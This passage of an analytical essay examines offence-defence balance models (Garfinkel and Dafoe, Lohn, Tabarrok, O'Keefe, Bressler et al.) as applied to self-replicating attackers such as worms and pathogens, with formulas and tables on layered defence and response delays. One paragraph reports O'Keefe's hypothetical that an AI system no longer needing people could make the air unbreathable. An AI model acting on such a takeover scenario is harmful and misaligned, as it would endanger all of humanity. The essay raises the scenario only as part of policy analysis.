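| 3 | 2.1 | 99% |
| 5 | 2.5 | over 99% |
| 7 | 2.1 | 99% |
| 9 | 0.9 | 90% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

The average number of flaws the attacker can use starts falling once each side has found half of all the flaws. That helps the defender if the attackers need several flaws at once, as the makers of Stuxnet did when they used four Windows zero days to attack an Iranian nuclear plant. But Code Red and Slammer each needed only one. Against such an attacker, a defender who matches the attacker's effort gains almost nothing until almost every flaw has been found.

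The model also makes defence look too easy because it counts a flaw as closed once the defenders know about it. Code Red and Slammer both spread through flaws that already had patches.

Some of the model's other assumptions may be too favourable to the attacker. If both sides search with similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, leaving fewer that only the attackers know about. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore leave open whether automated searching helps attackers in the short run. They expect it to help defenders in the long run if defenders can find most flaws faster than programmers introduce new ones.

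### When growth ends up helping the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together guarantee this pattern:

- a point with the greatest possible defence holds
- a defender who invests enough can give every point that defence
- at some lower level of investment, the attacker is much stronger than the defender at one or more points
- the attack as a whole achieves something if it succeeds anywhere, and nothing if it fails everywhere

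Missile defence probably fails the requirement that the defender can cover every point. Suppose a warship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of destroying its target. Then 9 per cent of the missiles get past. If every missile that gets past hits the ship, an attack with 10 missiles scores about one hit, and an attack with 100 scores nine, even though the ship has fired ten times as many interceptors. In general, the expected number of hits is

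Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

where P is the chance that an interceptor destroys its missile and Q is the chance that a surviving missile hits. If A and D both double, the number of hits doubles too. The ship could escape this only by filling the sky with interceptors, which would get in one another's way or destroy each other.

Defensive drones might be able to fill the sky. They can hover, coordinate their movements and take on several attackers in turn. As both swarms grow, the advantage could therefore go to the attacker at first and the defender later, though Garfinkel and Dafoe think this is far from certain. Neutrophils are more like drones than interceptors, since one neutrophil can kill about 20 bacteria.

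### When the attacker's force grows by itself

Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work. In their models, both sides commit everything they have in a single round, and A and D are fixed. But a self-replicating attacker may start with A = 1 and reach A = 1,000,000 the next day without anyone spending more.

The simplest contest success function used by economists shows how much this matters. It makes the attacker's chance of winning, p, equal to the attacker's share of the total forces:

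p = A/(A + D)

If an attacker that starts with force A grows unopposed at rate r until the defenders respond after a delay T, its force is by then A·e^(rT), and

p = A·e^(rT)/(A·e^(rT) + D)

To keep the attacker's chance of winning down to p, the defender therefore needs

D = A·e^(rT) × (1 − p)/p

The required defence grows exponentially with the delay. The table assumes a single attacker that doubles every hour and a defender who will accept a 1 per cent chance of losing.

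| Delay | Attackers | Defenders needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99 |
| 5 hours | 32 | about 3,200 |
| 10 hours | 1,024 | about 101,000 |
| 20 hours | about 1 million | about 104 million |
| 30 hours | about 1.1 billion | about 106 billion |

If an attacker and a defender cost the same to build, Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio goes from 1:99 to about 1:101,000 in the first ten hours. The offence-defence balance for a replicator therefore means little unless it is given with the defender's delay in responding. Responding one doubling time sooner helps as much as doubling the defence.

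Some versions of the formula square both forces, which gives numerical superiority more weight. The defender then needs only about ten defenders for each attacker instead of 99, but the number of defenders needed still doubles every hour. The formula is also crude, because it ignores the time defenders spend searching and gives even a lone attacker some chance against a defence of any size. But in any formula where the defence must keep a fixed ratio to the attacking force, the required defence grows exponentially because the attacking force does. This growth ends only when the attacker runs out of material, and there may be little left to defend by then.

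### Why complete coverage still helps

One mechanism from Garfinkel and Dafoe's models carries over to replicators. A small attack succeeds by finding a gap in the defence, so it fails once the defender has covered everything. Similarly, a spore will fail wherever it lands if nearby defenders can always find and destroy it before it multiplies.

Taken literally, the invasion model implies that the defender in the example above, with an army of 5, can hold the border against an attacker of any size, because only one unit of attackers can fight at each point. This seems to contradict the 1997 argument that a surrounding mass must win in the end, but the model has only one round. The half-unit of defenders at a point can destroy one unit of attackers, but the fight destroys the defenders as well, so a second unit of attackers could then cross unopposed.

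Garfinkel and Dafoe expected that more rounds would usually leave the basic pattern unchanged, though they had not explored this in depth. They may be right about two armies that replace their losses at similar rates, but a wave that converts its surroundings can replace its losses much faster than a besieged defender. Complete coverage therefore protects against spores, but it protects against a wave only if the defenders can also replace their losses between attacks.

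Gaps are more dangerous when the attacker replicates. In the models of invasions and software flaws, overall success is the sum of the successes at each point, so one small gap causes a small loss. A replicator that finds a gap can multiply there and attack the neighbouring points in force. Suppose a territory has 1,000 compartments and defenders guard all but one. A single spore that lands at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of reaching the unguarded compartment. If a thousand spores land independently, the chance that at least one reaches it is 63 per cent, and its descendants can then emerge in large numbers.

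However, a gap matters only if the attacker can grow in it. For a replicator that spreads between hosts, as measles does, coverage is sufficient when no group of unprotected hosts is large and connected enough to keep the reproduction number above 1. Achieving this can take far fewer resources than protecting every host.

### Layers of defence

A defender can also place several barriers in the attacker's way. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology calculated how well this would work if AI let attackers launch huge numbers of different attacks on a computer network. A revised version (Lohn, 2026) kept the same model.

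Suppose each of n layers fails against an attack with probability p, and the failures are independent. One attack gets through all the layers with probability pⁿ, so the chance that at least one of N attacks gets through is

L = 1 − (1 − pⁿ)^N

When both pⁿ and L are small, this is close to N × pⁿ. In Lohn's example, five attackers face ten layers that each fail 43 per cent of the time. A single attacker gets through all ten with probability 0.43¹⁰, or about 0.02 per cent. The chance that at least one of the five gets through is about 0.1 per cent, so several weak layers can together make a strong defence.

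Adding layers has a dramatic effect on the number of attackers that the defence can face at the same level of risk:

| Layers, each failing 43% of the time | Attackers for a 0.1% chance of a breach |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 20 | about 21,000 |
| 30 | about 100 million |

Layered defence is a rare case where exponential growth favours the defender. Suppose the number of attackers doubles every day, each attacker makes one attempt a day, and each layer stops half of the attempts that reach it. If the defender adds one layer a day, the expected number of breaches per day stays the same, because there are twice as many attackers but each is half as likely to get through. Five attackers facing ten layers have a 0.5 per cent chance of a breach on the first day. Twenty days later, more than 5 million attackers face 30 layers, and the chance of a breach that day is still 0.5 per cent.

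A defender who only keeps pace still faces a constant daily risk, which adds up to about 9 per cent over 20 days. If the defender adds two layers a day instead, the daily risk halves each day and the total never exceeds 1 per cent.

Nobody could add layers quickly enough against a worm like Slammer, but such a worm can double only until it runs out of vulnerable computers. Slammer had 75,000 to infect, which allowed only about 16 doublings from a single copy, so 17 extra layers of this quality, installed beforehand, would have offset all of its growth. In practice, the number of useful layers is limited because, as Lohn notes, each may slow down the system, annoy its users or cost money.

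Layers can also work without stopping anyone, if they delay attackers long enough for defenders to notice and remove them. If getting past a layer takes as long as defenders typically need to detect an attacker, the attacker has a 37 per cent chance of getting past it unnoticed. The chance of getting past ten such layers unnoticed is about 1 in 22,000. Making both sides faster by the same factor doesn't change these odds, but it lets attackers make more attempts per day. A few more layers can again make up for this.

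### Copies that succeed or fail together

Lohn's results depend on each attack being different, but copies of a worm are all alike. Lohn notes that a worm's attempts on a given target typically all fail or all succeed. If a million independent attackers tried the ten layers in the example, about 200 would get through. A million identical copies would have a 0.02 per cent chance of all getting through, and otherwise all would fail.

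Identical copies are therefore less likely to get in, but they do far more damage if they succeed, because whatever defeats the layers at one target will defeat the same layers everywhere else. In the race where defenders add one layer a day, each new layer now stops either all the copies or none of them, with equal probability, instead of stopping half. There is about a 3 per cent chance that five new layers in a row will all fail, and by then the attackers will be 32 times as numerous.

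This can help the defender. One filter that recognised Slammer could block every copy that reached it, just as one good vaccine can work against billions of copies of a virus. But the defender must then find at least one layer that works against this particular attacker, and cannot rely on many layers being good on average.

Layers can also share a weakness. If there is a 1 per cent chance that one stolen password opens all ten layers, the risk from a single attacker is at least 1 per cent, almost 50 times what the formula gives. Adding ten more layers that accept the same password would not bring the risk below 1 per cent, so ten layers with different weaknesses are much better than twenty that share one. Stolen login details were a shared weakness for NotPetya's victims, and the handedness of immune molecules might be one in defences against mirror bacteria.

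Lohn also considered attackers that learn. If a layer stays broken once an attacker has found a way past it, the attacker can work through the layers one at a time. The expected number of failed attempts is then

n × (1 − p)/p

For ten layers that each fail 43 per cent of the time, this is about 13. An attacker that had to get past all ten in a single attempt would need about 4,600 attempts on average. The attacker's work now grows only in proportion to the number of layers, so the defender has lost the exponential advantage.

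Detection can restore it. In another of Lohn's examples, 15 layers each take about 20 attempts to break, and the defenders have a 5 per cent chance of noticing each attempt. Even with 100,000 attackers, the chance that any of them gets through unnoticed is under 5 per cent. Doubling the number of layers, the difficulty of each layer or the chance of detection reduces that chance to roughly one in a hundred million.

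That example assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, and that defenders repair every broken layer as soon as they catch an attacker. Copying undermines the first assumption, because a replicator that has found a way past a layer can pass it on to all its descendants. The whole population may then need only as many failed attempts as a single learner, and the defence depends on repairing the layers before the descendants use what they have inherited.

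### Does the balance ever change for long?

Maxwell Tabarrok, an American economics writer, argues that the offence-defence balance rarely changes, even during technological revolutions. His main evidence is the share of the world's people killed in war each year since 1400. It varies enormously from year to year but shows almost no long-term trend, although armies have gone from swords to air strikes. He also points out that computing has become millions of times cheaper, yet neither hackers nor their opponents have won a lasting victory. One possible reason is that everyone has to both attack and defend. Invaders have to hold what they conquer, and hackers have to protect their own computers.

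He later added that people adapt. When guns were inaccurate, an assassin had to get close to a president, so guards could concentrate on keeping strangers away. *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* explains that accurate long-range rifles greatly helped assassins. But presidents and their guards can change what they do in response, so assassinations do not rise in proportion to improvements in the weapon.

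Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who works on AI policy, replied in *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* that deaths in war don't measure the balance. Easy attack may lead to more wars, but easy defence may make wars longer and deadlier, as in the First World War. He thought changes in territory would be a better guide. Four countries now control about 30 per cent of the world's land, whereas the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago surely controlled far less than 1 per cent.

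He also argued that a temporary advantage can be enough. It doesn't help a conquered people if their conquerors later have trouble defending the land. And an AI system might not have to protect itself from its own weapons. For example, if it no longer needed people to maintain it, it could make the air unbreathable at little risk to itself.

O'Keefe's weakest argument is that the deadliest wars have been killing a larger share of humanity, which he takes as a sign that weapons are becoming more destructive. One reader answered that wars have also come to involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War killed an estimated 4.5 per cent of the population, but it barely affects a worldwide figure because the rest of the world wasn't involved.

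O'Keefe's argument is more convincing than Tabarrok's for replicators. Tabarrok's data cover centuries, while a fast replicator could decide a conflict in hours or weeks, and such a brief advantage would not show up in a long-run average. People could adapt to the Blaster worm, as Microsoft did by changing its firewall, because the worm did limited damage and left them time to respond, but adaptation cannot protect a society from an attacker that wins the first time.

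### One balance or many?

A 2026 essay on the blog The Course Correct goes further and argues that there is no single offence-defence balance, because it depends on who is attacking whom, where and for what purpose. In its imaginary example, Countryland would have to spend three times as much as mountainous Nationplace to take half of its territory, so the balance is 3:1. If Countryland wanted all of Nationplace, whose population is too small to defend the whole country, the balance might be 1:1. If it attacked Stateground, which has a long exposed coast, the balance might be 1:2.

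Each pair of countries also has two balances, because either could attack. If Nationplace could take half of Countryland for a sixth of what the defence would cost, its balance as an attacker is 1:6. Multiplying 3:1 by 1:6 gives 1:2, which Glaser and Kaufmann called the compound balance. Attacking is a better use of money than defending for both countries, even though one balance favours defence.

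The essay then describes how a purely defensive technology can make an attack more likely. Countryland builds walls that nobody can cross. Stateground has biological weapons but has never used them, for fear that the disease would return to its own people. The walls remove that fear.

The evidence in earlier sections supports the claim that technologies have no fixed offence-defence balance. Firewalls work against Blaster but not against Shai-Hulud, and vaccinating most people protects the rest from measles but not from tetanus. The concern about walls also applies to respirators and shelters, since a government whose own people had them might be less afraid to release a pathogen.

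The idea of a balance still has some use. *Is there a meaningful offense-defense balance of technological, geographical, and human factors* argues that technology, considered together with geography, affects whether a state can achieve its aims by aggression. For replicators, we can sensibly say that a particular defence beats a particular attacker up to a certain size and after a certain delay. The compound balance is less useful for replicators, because a worm or a bacterium has no territory that the defender could threaten in return.

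### Why a moderate advantage for attackers can be worst

Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two equal states that choose how much to spend on arms and whether to attack. In the model, states are best off when defence has a large advantage and worst off when attackers have an intermediate advantage. If the attackers' advantage grows further, states become somewhat better off again. This challenges the assumption, made by most scholars, that the easier attack becomes, the worse off states are.

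When defence is very easy, two states can deter each other with a few weapons and spend their money on other things. As attacking becomes easier, each needs more weapons to deter the other, so peace becomes more expensive. Eventually deterrence fails and the states go to war. They arm most heavily when attack and defence are about equally easy, because extra weapons then make the most difference to who wins. If attack becomes much easier than defence, who attacks matters more than who has the bigger army, so the states spend less on arms. Wars also become shorter, since fewer campaigns end in stalemate.

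The winner of a quick war also has no rival left to arm against. Bressler and colleagues give the unification of Japan as an example. For more than a century, its warlords fought almost continually but could not conquer and hold much territory. Better military organisation and new technology then allowed three successive leaders to unite the country by about 1600, and a long peace followed. Similarly, in China, the state of Qin completed its conquest of the other states in 221 BC, after a campaign of only nine years.

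Bressler and colleagues urge caution about these results because leaders have often expected quick victories and got long wars, as Germany did when it invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq did when it invaded Iran in 1980. They add that uniting by agreement would be better than uniting by war. The October 2024 version of their paper had not been peer reviewed, and historical examples chosen to fit a model are weak evidence for it.

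A very large offensive advantage can do good only if there is a winner who benefits from the peace. If the attacker consumes the society it defeats, nobody benefits from a shorter war, and a greater offensive advantage only makes things worse. The model is still useful as a warning about the intermediate range, where a society might pay for an expensive standing defence for decades and then lose anyway.

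Deterrence doesn't apply well to self-replicating attackers either. In a simplified form of the model, peace is worth V to a state, victory is worth W and defeat is worth nothing. The state gains by attacking only if its chance of winning is greater than V/W. If peace is worth 10 and victory 15, it will attack only if its chance is better than two in three. If the cost of arms reduces the value of peace to 8, a 54 per cent chance is enough.

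For an attacker with nothing to lose, V is zero and any chance of winning is enough to justify attacking. A bacterium or a computer worm doesn't weigh its chances, so only the people who might release it can be deterred. A government with cities to protect has a great deal to lose from retaliation, while someone who expects to die in the attack or remain unidentified has much less.

A good defence might still discourage such a person by making failure likely. The Course Correct expresses doubt that defensive technology will deter much, and replicators give a particular reason to agree. Sending an army that will probably lose is expensive, but a replicator builds most of its own force. Once someone has made the first copy, releasing it takes few further resources, so even a small chance of success may seem worth taking.
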